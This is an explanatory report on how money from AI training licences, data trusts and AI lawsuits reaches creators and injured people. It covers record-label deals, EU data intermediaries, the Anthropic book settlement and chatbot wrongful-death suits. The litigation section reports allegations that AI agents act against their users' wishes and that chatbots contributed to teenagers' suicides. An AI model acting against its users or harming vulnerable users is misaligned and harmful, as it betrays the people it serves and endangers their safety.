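Photographers who sell through Shutterstock keep their copyright too. Shutterstock pays them through a Contributor Fund, in proportion to how much of their work was in the datasets sold. This is the kind of scheme in the stock-photo model where paying creators made them lose their customers. Shutterstock doesn't disclose how much of each fee it keeps, so nobody outside the company can calculate the photographers' share. Prices elsewhere suggest that individual payments are small. Freepik, another image library, sold about 200 million images for two to four cents each. A photographer with 2,000 pictures in a sale like that would get $40 to $80 even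 if the library kept nothing.

When developers pay for access to files rather than for copyright, the money goes to whoever holds the files, even if a creator owns the copyright. Reema Selhi of DACS, the British artists' society, told the Lords committee that agreements with image banks are "content deals", which pay for good files and the descriptions attached to them. Developers who think training is lawful without permission will pay for convenient access but not for copyright. DACS offered AI companies a small bank of 200,000 high-quality images, some exclusive, but no company wanted to pay. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, suspects that developers call these deals "access" for legal reasons, since an established market in training licences would weaken their fair-use defence.

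### What the record labels promised

Music rights owners often sue, and they have long argued over how to share the money. The three largest labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the AI song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Each settlement included a licence for future products. Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that AI music companies had shown more demand for licences than other AI developers, partly because they expect labels to sue and partly because they employ people who care about music.

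Universal said its licences would bring new income to artists and songwriters, who could choose whether to take part. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new AI-generated music. That promise covers the music an AI system generates more clearly than the material used to train it. A label normally owns its artists' recordings, or controls them for decades, and could license them for training without an artist's consent unless the contract forbids it.

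Neither label published a sum or a formula for dividing it, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the labels' AI deals as unclear on creators' pay. ProMarket (2025) notes that the companies present deals such as Universal's and Sony's licences with Udio and Spotify as fair compensation for creators. Whether the deals compensate creators fairly depends on the form the money takes.

A typical recording contract gives the artist a percentage of the income from that artist's own recordings. The label keeps that money until it has recovered the advance it paid the artist up front. Three kinds of payment fit badly into this arrangement. A settlement for past copying may not be tied to any particular recording. Shares in the AI company bring in no cash until the label sells them. An advance from the AI company to the label is tied to particular recordings only as people use them, and the label may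 keep any part still unassigned when the deal ends.

Suppose a label receives $100 million: $40 million to settle its lawsuit, $20 million in shares and a $40 million advance on usage fees. Over the life of the licence, usage accounts for only $16 million of the advance. Artists on a 25% royalty are credited with $4 million on that $16 million, or 4% of the total. If half of the $4 million is credited to artists who still owe the label for their own advances, the label pays out only $2 million without breaking any contract.

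Labels sometimes share more than they must. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in 2018, she announced that the label had agreed to share the proceeds with its artists if it sold its Spotify shares, without deducting what they owed the label. Universal had acquired those shares partly through licensing, as it might acquire shares in an AI company. It put the promise in writing only when negotiating with one of the most valuable musicians in the world. During the talks with Suno and Udio, Bloomberg reported that the labels wanted small stakes in both companies, but neither Universal nor Warner announced one.

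Newton-Rex gave a plainer example from the AI developer Stability AI, where he helped license 800,000 songs from an audio company for a share of revenue. A revenue share is easier to trace to songs than a lump sum, but it can turn out to be zero.

### The owners' reply

Owners answer that they paid for the work and took the risk. A newspaper pays its reporters whether or not anyone buys the story, and labels give many musicians advances that their records never earn back. *Le Monde*'s newsroom cost an estimated €81 million in 2025, and its digital-only subscribers brought in €72 million. AI licensing revenue helps close that gap, and a reporter may gain more from a paper that can afford to keep her than from a bonus. Stratton, a former lawyer for the American publishers' association, makes a similar case for direct licensing, which he expects to help publishers and authors keep producing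 new work.

The argument is strongest for employers like News Corp, which paid the full cost of the articles it sold. Even there, its strength depends on what the company does with the money, and nothing obliges it to spend any on journalism. The argument is weaker for Wiley's journals, because universities and public funders pay the researchers, and journals usually don't pay the academics who review their articles. Wiley did edit, publish and store the articles, which has some value. Reddit paid for servers and engineers, but its writers and most of its moderators were volunteers. By the test for intermediary capture, Reddit and the journal publishers have a weaker case than the newspapers, although newspaper staff complain more loudly.

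Weinberg (2024) argues that large media companies use calls to pay creators as a way to collect as much of the licensing money as possible for themselves. They have no reason to set a standard for everyone else, since money that goes to outsiders reduces what they can get in their own deals. His argument fits the contracts better than the idea that direct deals will gradually spread to smaller creators.

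### What creators who get paid have in common

Most creators who receive money controlled something that the seller or buyer could not get without their agreement. HarperCollins needed authors' signatures to license their books. Developers paid creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished video because they could not scrape it from the web. Independent musicians who control their own recordings received €0.30 to €2 a track.

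An opt-in clause makes the publisher responsible for getting consent. HarperCollins had to find its authors and offer them enough money to agree. Under an opt-out rule, people who do nothing are treated as consenting. Newton-Rex said that when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did. It is unlikely that all the others had considered the terms.

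Reverted rights work in the same way. An author who has them can sell alone and keep all the money, as in the Anthropic settlement, though that is still little if the price is low. At those prices, a musician who owns a 12-song album outright would get at most €24 for it, less than a tenth of what AFP's journalists get each year without owning anything.

Reputation is the hardest feature to test, because companies with a reputation to protect often had a legal reason to pay as well. HarperCollins wants its authors' next books and took advice from their agents, but it also needed the authors' consent. Shutterstock comes closest to a case where only reputation matters, since it depends on people continuing to upload pictures. Academics who need to publish in particular journals are less able to punish a publisher by leaving.

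A union helps journalists most when the law gives them a claim to licensing money and the union knows how much the deal is worth. Most American newsroom unions have never seen the terms of their employers' AI licences, according to Briefly, and few have won a share. French unions have a legal claim to the money but don't always know the figures. *Amendement n° AC20* (Balanant, 2025), which a committee of the National Assembly adopted in February 2025, would make publishers tell the unions how much online platforms had paid them. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed a minimum share of 25% for journalists and other authors, which *Le Monde* already pays. The minimum would be worth little without the disclosure, because journalists couldn't check whether they had received it.

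## Data trusts and data unions in practice

Creators who got paid for AI licences usually controlled something the buyer could not get without them. Someone with a medical file, a search history and a few hundred forum posts rarely has that kind of control. Supporters of data trusts and data unions want such people to pool their data, or their legal rights over it, and let someone bargain for all of them.

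### Loyal trustees and competing mediators

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) starts from the rights that European data protection law already gives people. A person can ask a company what data it holds about her, move some of it elsewhere and sometimes have it deleted. Few people use these rights, and some large organisations told researchers that they had never received a request for access, although the right was more than fifteen years old. Under the proposal, members of a trust would pool their rights and a trustee would use them on everyone's behalf. For example, a trust could arrange in advance for medical researchers to see its members' supermarket loyalty-card records, which may show what people eat more accurately than their own reports do.

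The trustees would have a fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty that the law requires of people who manage others' affairs. They could draw a salary but could not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. Delacroix and Lawrence compare them to a doctor, who breaks such a duty if she stands to profit from the drugs she prescribes. If a member sued, the burden would be on the trustees to prove that they had acted in the members' interest.

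The second protection is that members can switch trusts. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore want many trusts with different terms, some sharing data freely for research and others seeking the highest price. They reject a proposal to make platforms the fiduciaries, because a platform owes its shareholders a profit from the same data.

In 2018 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed "mediators of individual data", whose main job would be to bargain over price. *Community by Design* (2025) groups them with data trusts, data cooperatives and the "data unions" that Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner proposed. The argument, which comes from labour economics, is that people who produce data are working for the platforms and that one worker has no power to negotiate. Competition is the main safeguard against capture, since members can leave a mediator that keeps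 too much. Noema's essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, set in an imagined future, adds voting to a similar scheme, so that members can change a coalition's decisions without leaving it.

Delacroix and Lawrence worry about people losing control over what strangers can learn and decide about them, and think payment does little to address that harm. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that people who are short of cash would feel the most pressure to sell their data, so the poor could end up with the least protection. A data trust that pays its members nothing may therefore be doing what they joined it for, and the share of money that reaches members is a fair test only of schemes that promise income.

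### Pilots without members to pay

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran three government-funded pilots between December 2018 and March 2019. The pilots covered data for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, data on food waste in supply chains, and data from the London borough of Greenwich on parking spaces and a housing block's heating system. In Greenwich, the team held interviews and workshops and drafted a design. Blandford, who worked on the project, called the pilots "alphas that test out an idea".

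None of the pilots ended with a working trust, so there were no members, sales or payments. The wildlife partner was still looking for money to set one up. The food waste pilot struggled because too few of the companies and organisations holding data could spare the time, according to Tech Monitor (2019). The ODI reported "huge demand" to explore data trusts, but interest in exploring an idea at the government's expense is weak evidence that anyone would pay for the result.

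In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative announced three pilots that came closer to what Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023). One was for the residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and another was for families in Born in Scotland, a study that follows pregnancies and the babies born from them. The third concerned family doctors' records in England, where more than a million people had opted out of a government plan to share patients' data. Researchers asked people why they had opted out and whether they would find a trust more acceptable, according to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects*.

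Two grant-makers funded the Manchester project. All three pilots aimed at research or local benefits, and none announced a plan to pay members.

Pilots like these can show which laws get in the way, how long organisations take to agree and whether patients like the idea. They cannot show whether trustees would stay loyal, because the trustees have had no income to keep for themselves. They also cannot show whether members would notice a bad deal and leave, or whether a trust could pay its staff once the grant ran out. The Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who build such projects or work on related topics. It found that projects performed many of a data trust's functions but that performing all of them "remains a challenge". The respondents were optimistic about the idea, which is to be expected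 of people who chose to work on it.

### Europe's neutral intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act makes some of these safeguards law. A company that connects people or businesses with users of their data may charge for the service, but it may not sell the data or build its own product from it. It must run the service through a separate legal entity, and its prices may not depend on whether the customer buys anything else from the company. These rules bring the company close to the honest intermediary in Dai and colleagues' model, which keeps only enough money to cover its running costs.

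The European Commission expected 100 to 150 providers, but only 27 had registered by November 2025. By May 2026 its public register listed 33, of which 22 were in France or the Netherlands. Some serve businesses rather than individuals. The register does not record how many people each provider represents, what it earns or what it passes on, so nobody can use it to calculate coverage or the share of earnings passed on.

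Slow governments explain part of the shortfall. In 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states for failing to name an authority to supervise the providers, and six still had not named one in November 2025. Providers also blame the rules. At a meeting of the EU's data advisory board, half of the respondents called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome. Others complained that they could not enrich the data or analyse it across sectors. These complaints are plausible, because a rule that stops an intermediary from exploiting its customers' data also removes its most obvious source of income, though the companies making them would profit from looser rules.

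The Commission has proposed merging the Act into another law, the Data Act, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Providers would no longer have to notify the authorities. Registration would be voluntary, and only registered providers could use the official label, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package weakens the safeguards for intermediaries and gives more control to companies that hold data. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that two committees of the European Parliament had agreed on a draft with new rules on intermediation. If registration becomes voluntary, people will probably have to look for the label to be sure that their intermediary is neutral.

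### Cooperatives and data unions

Some cooperatives give members a return, though not necessarily in money. Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative, analyses its members' data to help them work more profitably. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, makes data available for purposes that benefit society. Vana, the data-pooling network that Anna Kazlauskas's company created, is closer to a data union.

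It is hard to tell how much AI developers have paid to unions of this kind, or how much the unions have passed on. The European rules that make collecting societies publish annual reports apply to copyright, not to personal data. Without comparable accounts, a union's own announcements are a poor basis for working out its share of the money. Members may have received money, but without these figures they can't compare unions, which competition between unions requires.

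### Why there is little money to divide

*The Economics of Social Data* (2020) gives one reason why a single person's data is worth so little. Data about other people also reveals something about that person, which makes it easier for platforms to acquire large datasets. This affects a data union's bargaining power.

Suppose a developer wants health records, and their value to it in dollars is 1,000 times the square root of their number. A union's 10,000 records are then worth $100,000, but losing any one of them would cost the developer only about $5. The table shows the most the developer would pay for all 10,000 in different circumstances.

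| Who sells the 10,000 records | Most the developer would pay | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| One union | $100,000 | $10.00 |
| Two rival unions of 5,000 members each | $58,600 | $5.86 |
| Each person alone | $50,000 | $5.00 |
| One union, when the developer already has 30,000 similar records | $26,800 | $2.68 |

Two rival unions get less than a single union would because each can withhold only half of the records, and the developer loses less than a third of the value if it does without one of them. Competition protects members from a union that keeps too much of the income, but it also weakens each union's bargaining position with the developer. A single union could keep 41% of its income and still leave its members as well off as they would be with two rival unions that kept nothing.

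The last row is the most realistic for ordinary text and pictures, which developers can often copy from the open web. If the union cost $3 per member to run, it would lose money on that deal. Running costs can be far higher; ALCS's are £50 per writer. Records that are hard to find elsewhere, such as those of patients with a rare disease, should earn more.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licences, and that better ways to measure each contribution would not change that. The computer scientist Nick Vincent, who supports collective bargaining over data, acknowledges that one group can reduce another's power to charge by sharing its own work openly.

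A union could still demand a price if it had a legal right to stop developers from using the data. Trusts mostly lack such a right. The ODI says that data trusts are "not legal trusts", and a legal report it commissioned concluded that a trust cannot hold data as property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust can hold rights instead of things. Trustees commonly hold bank accounts, for instance, which are only claims against the bank.

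Delacroix and Lawrence concede that European law doesn't let people hand their rights of access, transfer and deletion to a trustee, so legislators would have to change it. Those rights also have gaps. A company can refuse to delete data if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it, and the right to transfer data doesn't cover a credit score the company worked out itself. Companies have a month to answer a request for access, while Delacroix and Lawrence think trusts would need answers within milliseconds.

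European law lets people authorise certain non-profit bodies to act on their behalf by complaining to a regulator, going to court and, where national law allows, collecting compensation. A trust might therefore find it easier to win money for its members after a company has misused their data than to withhold the data beforehand.

Deletion may also come too late, because a model keeps what it has learned after its developer deletes the training data (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Leaving a union after training therefore has little effect on the developer, unless the developer needs fresh data.

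### A clearing house that developers could not avoid

Utsunomiya and colleagues want regulators to set up "Data Trusts or Collective Management Organizations" as central clearing houses for training data. A developer would pay one standard fee, and an algorithm would divide it among authors. Developers could use a work only if its owner had signalled permission. In the example, this rule would move the union from the bottom row of the table to the top, because the developer could no longer use similar records without permission.

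Vincent argues that some AI developers might accept stricter rules because the rules could also stop rivals from training cheaper models on the text that developers sell. In his hypothetical example, a company is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a rival model trained this way. It backs rules that stop the copying but require it to pay $3 billion for data, which leaves it $2 billion better off. Vincent admits that the company would gain even more from rules that exempted it and applied to everyone else.

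The clearing house would be a collecting society in most respects. The trustee's duty could make it different by putting the burden on the clearing house to justify how it splits the money. An author who challenged a split, as one did at VG Wort, would then have an easier case. Members could withdraw, but this would protect them less than in Delacroix and Lawrence's plan because they would have no rival trust to join.

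Loyalty also does not settle how to divide the money, since every extra dollar for one member comes from the others. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest weighting payments by Data Shapley values, which measure how much an item improves a model on average when it is added to different mixtures of other data. In the example, each of the 10,000 identical records would earn $10, even though losing any single one would cost the developer only $5. Real records are not identical, calculating the values for billions of them would take a lot of computing, and most authors could not check the result.

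Compulsion is harder to defend for medical records than for books, because people may have reasons to refuse that no fee would overcome. Delacroix and Lawrence consider a milder version, a publicly funded default trust that would manage the data of anyone who had not chosen a trust, much as some workers join a pension scheme automatically. They want frequent reminders and an easy way to leave, and they urge caution about the paternalism involved. A default would cover more people and leave room for rival trusts, but someone would have to pay the trustees and insure them against claims. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether governments should fund trustees as they do doctors. This would spare members a deduction from already small payments, but it would make the trustees depend on a government that may want the data itself.

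## Which harms are pursued, and what developers do after paying

A data trust could go to court for its members, but so far most AI cases have begun when a lawyer, a company or a state decided suing was worth the cost. Those decisions determine which harms lead to payment. They also affect what developers change, because a company has little reason to stop a practice nobody sues over.

### What the dockets contain

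J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counts 73 new AI lawsuits in the first half of 2026. J.S. Held is a consulting firm that sells expert help in such disputes. Its subsidiary Ocean Tomo reports 62 for 2024 and 84 for 2025. At the first-half rate, 2026 would end with 146, about three-quarters more than 2025, although J.S. Held says filings are on pace to more than double.

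Claims by copyright owners and other content creators make up most of the 426 cases on the firm's list. The list may lean towards copyright because the firm's intellectual property office compiles it. But Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026), lawyers who survey AI litigation for the firm Jones Walker, also rank copyright first, both by number of cases and by money at stake.

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) used a language model to sort 559 federal court opinions by subject and checked its labels against a sample. In 217 opinions, the AI was only a litigation tool, as when someone filed a document that a chatbot had written. The table covers the other 342.

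| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 5% |

In 96 of the 135 opinions in the first row, a company that owned an AI system was suing another owner or a user, typically over a patent, a trademark or trade secrets. Only 29 involved claims by people or companies whose work an AI developer had used. Privacy claims by people whose data a company had collected were at least as common as these.

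Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance account for 15% of its 988 incidents but only 6% of the opinions in the table. Privacy accounts for 8% of incidents and 13% of opinions. The comparison is rough, because the two lists define privacy differently, and an incident may involve one person or a million. Copying books for training barely counts as an incident. The opinions also leave out state courts and most cases that settle early.

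### Fixed damages and the lawyer's fee

The Anthropic case shows how much contingency-fee lawsuits can depend on statutory damages. If the owners of the 482,460 listed books had been able to claim only a proven loss, such as the $20 price of a copy, the class would have been owed about $9.6 million. A 25% fee would have been $2.4 million, less than a tenth of the roughly $27 million at which class counsel valued their time. At the statutory minimum of $750 a book, the claim starts at $362 million, and a 25% fee would be about $90 million. A firm working for a contingency fee could take the case only with statutory damages.

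Lawyers whose clients have not registered their works can bring a claim under a different US law, which forbids removing the author's name or the copyright notice from a work. That claim carries its own fixed damages, and courts generally don't require registration for it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks AI copyright suits, found the claim in 14 of 39 cases in March 2025. In five of them, the plaintiffs did not allege ordinary infringement.

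According to J.S. Held (2026), 93% of the AI suits it tracks are in the United States, clustered in California, New York and Illinois. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a University of Florida paper, points out that California has the technology and film companies and New York has the publishers. Illinois has neither, and Texas and Florida have far more people, but Illinois has a biometric law with fixed awards. In the newest wave of class actions J.S. Held tracks, plaintiffs bring biometric privacy claims against companies that trained AI models on people's voices.

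A fixed sum explains only part of the clustering, because copyright owners also include large companies that can pay their own lawyers and that sue to protect their business.

### Harms that earn no fee

A harm can go unpursued because the law gives no claim or because the claim is worth too little to a lawyer. Workers displaced by AI usually have no claim, because an American employer may generally replace a worker with software. Yu and Hutson looked for cases about AI taking people's jobs and found too few to keep it as a category.

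Artists who have not registered their work have the second problem. An illustrator whose pictures a developer copied may have a good infringement claim but no way to pay for a lawsuit without statutory damages. Publishers usually register novels, but few people register drawings they post online.

People misjudged by a scoring system often have a claim, but proving it is expensive. Suppose someone is wrongly refused a flat because of a tenant-screening score and loses $4,000. A lawyer's one-third share would be about $1,300, which pays for less than two and a half hours at $550, the lowest rate that class counsel charged in the Anthropic case. A class action is harder than it is for copied books, because the score affects each applicant differently. Some claims also require proof that the discrimination was intentional. Housing and employment law allow claims based on a system's effects alone,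 but the claimant still has to find out how the system treated people like her, and the company holds that information. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that many disputes over access to such evidence appear only in interim orders, never in final opinions, so counting opinions understates how common these disputes are.

Some of these people do get to court. Civil-rights statutes can make a losing defendant pay the claimant's lawyers, which helps when the loss is small. Hiring cases are becoming more common. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant alleges that software used by many employers was biased against people over 40. J.S. Held also reports a sharp rise in suits over insurers' use of AI to decide claims. A policyholder can point to a refusal and the sum the policy promised, so her position is closer to that of a registered book's owner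 than to the rejected tenant's.

New legislation may not fill the gap soon. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, but the AI developer xAI challenged it as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department asked to join the challenge. By July 2026, enforcement was on hold.

State attorneys general can sue over some harms that no one else can. A negligence claim normally requires an injury that has already happened, but a state can sue over a misleading statement about safety without finding an injured resident. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 raise harm to users' critical thinking and the danger of AI agents acting against their users' wishes. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

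### Families who sue for themselves

Suits over chatbots and self-harm don't fit the pattern of fixed damages. The injury is severe enough for one family's claim to support a lawyer without a class action. In September 2025, Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide (Garcia, 2025). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died and had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters.

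Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in October 2024. The defendants argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet and one of the claims but let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so she did not decide either question on full evidence.

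*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which follows the case through the dockets, reports that a California probate court approved a "global settlement" with numerous claimants in July and that the families' suits ended in October. The terms are not on the docket, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. As of late October, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

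The families' share of the money is therefore unknown. They have no publisher to split it with, and unlike class members they chose their own lawyers. If those lawyers took the customary third, about two-thirds reached the families. The settlement pays only the injured people who found a lawyer and sued. Families who stayed out kept their right to sue.

In June 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns the death of a 16-year-old. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight that the lawyers' motion described, over people aged 16 to 48. By December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination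 lets the families share the cost of evidence and experts while each keeps its own claim. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the families can't use strict product liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness, and their cases become more expensive to win.

Lawyers can therefore combine tiny, identical losses in a class action if a statute fixes the damages, and a death can support a suit of its own. But the wrongly rejected tenant's loss is too small to justify her own suit and too particular for a class action.

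### Whether anyone else would have sued

Defenders of class-action lawyers can reply that most of these cases would not exist if nobody were seeking fees. Yu and Hutson make a similar point about AI class actions. The record mostly supports them. Government bodies were plaintiffs in only 21 of the 342 opinions, and Texas did not use its biometric law against Facebook until private lawyers had won in Illinois. Nonprofits also bring important cases, as the ACLU did against Clearview. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, has filed about sixteen suits against OpenAI with other lawyers. But these groups can afford only a few cases at a time.

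There is also no evidence that copyright cases take lawyers away from tenants. Even if the fee in the Anthropic case had been half as large, a tenant's $4,000 claim would still have cost more to bring than it could recover. The gap between the two kinds of case comes from the statutes, and legislators could narrow it by setting fixed damages for wrongful automated decisions or by making companies pay claimants' lawyers more often.

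Letting fees decide which harms are pursued still has a drawback. Yu and Hutson observe that people harmed by a finished system often sue over how the company gathered data or advertised the product, because the law there is clearer or sets a fixed sum in damages. Developers then have more reason to be careful about where their data comes from than about whom their systems misjudge.

### What $3,000 a book deters

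Anthropic paid about $3,100 for each book on the settlement's list. A copy might have cost it $20, so the payment was about 155 times the price. That ratio makes the settlement look larger than it was, because Anthropic probably paid for only a fraction of the books it took. The table shows the payment per book taken, assuming different numbers of duplicates.

| Average files per book | Different books taken | Payment per book taken | Multiple of a $20 copy | Chance of having to pay at which piracy stops being cheaper |
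|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 million | $214 | 11 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 3.5 million | $429 | 21 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 1.4 million | $1,071 | 54 | 1.9% |
| 14.5 (only listed books) | 482,460 | $3,109 | 155 | 0.6% |

The last column divides the price of a copy by the payment. If each file was a different book, a developer expecting these terms would do better to buy the books once its chance of having to pay passed about one in eleven. Developers now face many suits, so the chance is probably higher. Another federal judge in California found Meta's use of pirated books to be fair use on nearly the same facts, though Dai and colleagues note that the ruling rested on the evidence in that case. Even if a developer thought half of all judges would excuse it, the expected payment in the top row would be five times the price of a copy.

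The comparison is less clear if pirating books saves a developer time. In September 2025, the month the settlement terms became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The $1.5 billion settlement came to about 12% of the new money, or less than four months of revenue. A developer that thought a pirated library would put it four months ahead of its rivals might have accepted that price. By Anthropic's account the files never went into a commercial model, in which case it gained very little for the money. The sum has since become easier to bear. Entangled Text put Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing at $81.3 billion, and the settlement is less than 2% of that. A rich company still has no reason to spend $3,100 on a book where $20 would do, but as its business grows, a penalty per book shrinks relative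 to the value of being early.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to training on books that a developer has bought, which Judge Alsup held to be fair use. Anthropic is paying for how it got the books, not for what it did with them. A developer that follows this reasoning buys one copy of each book. The author earns $2 from that sale at a 10% royalty, or nothing if the copy is second-hand. The settlement therefore gives developers a reason to pay for books, but not for training on them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) links to its report on a Justice Department filing, which argues that training on copyrighted writing does not break federal law. No appeals court had ruled on the question by late August 2026, according to Ryan and colleagues.

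### What companies changed

A change that a company agreed to in a settlement clearly results from the case, but changes made afterwards may have other causes. Some of the best-known changes came before any payment.

| Company | Change | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Destroy the pirated files | Settlement term |
| Facebook | Face recognition off unless users opt in | Settlement term |
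| SafeRent | No scoring of voucher holders for five years without outside validation | Settlement term |
| Udio and Suno | Licences from record labels | Part of the settlements |
| Clearview | No private access to its database | Settlement with the ACLU, without a payment to the people in it |
| Facebook | Closed its whole face-recognition system | Own decision, months after the Illinois settlement |
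| Anthropic | Bought and scanned printed books | Began before the authors sued |
| OpenAI | Parental controls for ChatGPT | A month after the Raine suit, before any payment |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s | After the first suits, before the settlement |

Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling describes how Anthropic turned to buying printed books in 2024, often second-hand, and cut off the bindings to scan them. The buying began months before the authors sued in August of that year, so the settlement can't have prompted it, though legal risk may well have.

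The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, which is a real change, though it may take time. Authors and publishers who opted out are suing over the same downloads, so Anthropic probably has to preserve at least some files as evidence. The settlement doesn't cover later conduct, so a second round of piracy would cost Anthropic again.

There is less evidence about other developers. Most of the well-known licensing deals, including News Corp's with OpenAI and the HarperCollins offer, date from 2024, so they can't be responses to the Anthropic payment, though publishers' lawsuits may have encouraged them. The evidence for deterrence is better in music, where, according to Newton-Rex, AI companies seek licences partly because they fear the labels' lawyers. The clearest development since the Anthropic case is more litigation. AI Law Wiki's *Cases* lists a suit against Anthropic,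 Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity by authors who opted out of the Anthropic settlement.

OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products while families were suing and legislators and regulators were asking questions, so no one can say how much the suits contributed. But the order of events suggests that the threat of a payment, along with the publicity, matters at least as much as the payment itself. Companies usually settle before a court reaches a judgment.

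Deterrence also needs a company that can pay. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, one day after a referee approved the last of the individual settlements that Moen describes. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The families should not be credited or blamed for the bankruptcy, because the company was spending far more than it earned. Bot Mutiny, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, puts its computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never passed $5.3 million a month. Google, a co-defendant, has far more money and had agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company in 2024, according to Dawn. Google's share of the settlements, if any, is not public.

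The company wants to sell its business and keep the app running in the meantime. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice reserves the right to object but imposes no requirements. A buyer could acquire the chatbots and the users' conversations without paying any of the families.

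## How payment routes shape political coalitions

When Character.AI went bankrupt, the state attorneys general had salaried lawyers who could write to the court within two days. The families had settled their cases and had no office to continue arguing for them. Intermediaries usually outlast the case that brought them in, so they are still around when legislators write the next law. Their position on that law may depend on how they earn their money.

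### Why some groups lobby and others don't

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with a shared interest often fail to lobby for it. A better law helps everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. The customer who lost $30 has as little reason to write to her legislator as she has to sue. A small group can do better, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can offer something only members get, such as insurance, and that their lobbying is a by-product.

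A collecting society fits this description closely. Writers join ALCS, the British authors' collecting society, for the royalties, and they get its lobbying as well. It has about 128,000 members, compared with 12,500 at the Society of Authors, a trade union that charges a subscription. The Association of Photographers has about 3,000 members, out of roughly 50,000 professional photographers in England and Wales, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The comparison somewhat overstates ALCS's advantage, because many of its members are academics who would have little use for a writers' union.

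Suppose a developer would pay £10 million for the planned British training licence only if the law required it. Each member of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) might get about £17, too little to justify spending an afternoon on lobbying. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) would have at least £1.1 million to cover its costs. It makes no profit, but its staff would have far more reason to lobby than any one writer. The same is true of a law firm that can earn $100 million from a case in which each book earns $3,000.

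If Olson is right, payments create a lobby for AI accountability that outlasts any single case. That lobby may also narrow its demands to what pays it, campaigning for licences and damages while neglecting safety rules and people who lose their jobs. Both effects are hard to prove, because publishers and record labels own rights themselves and would defend copyright anyway. Better evidence comes from cases where an intermediary asks for something different from what the people it represents say they want.

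### What writers say they want

ALCS's *A Brave New World* reports on the largest survey, which drew 13,574 responses between June and August 2024. ALCS emailed its members and advertised the survey on social media. The report gives no response rate, but if every respondent was a member, about one in ten members replied. More than half of respondents said that writing was not their main occupation.

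| Question | Yes | No | Unsure, or it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you want compensation for past training on your work? | 92% | 3% | 4% |
| Should developers ask your permission? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
| If the society secured payment for training, would you want to be part of it? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
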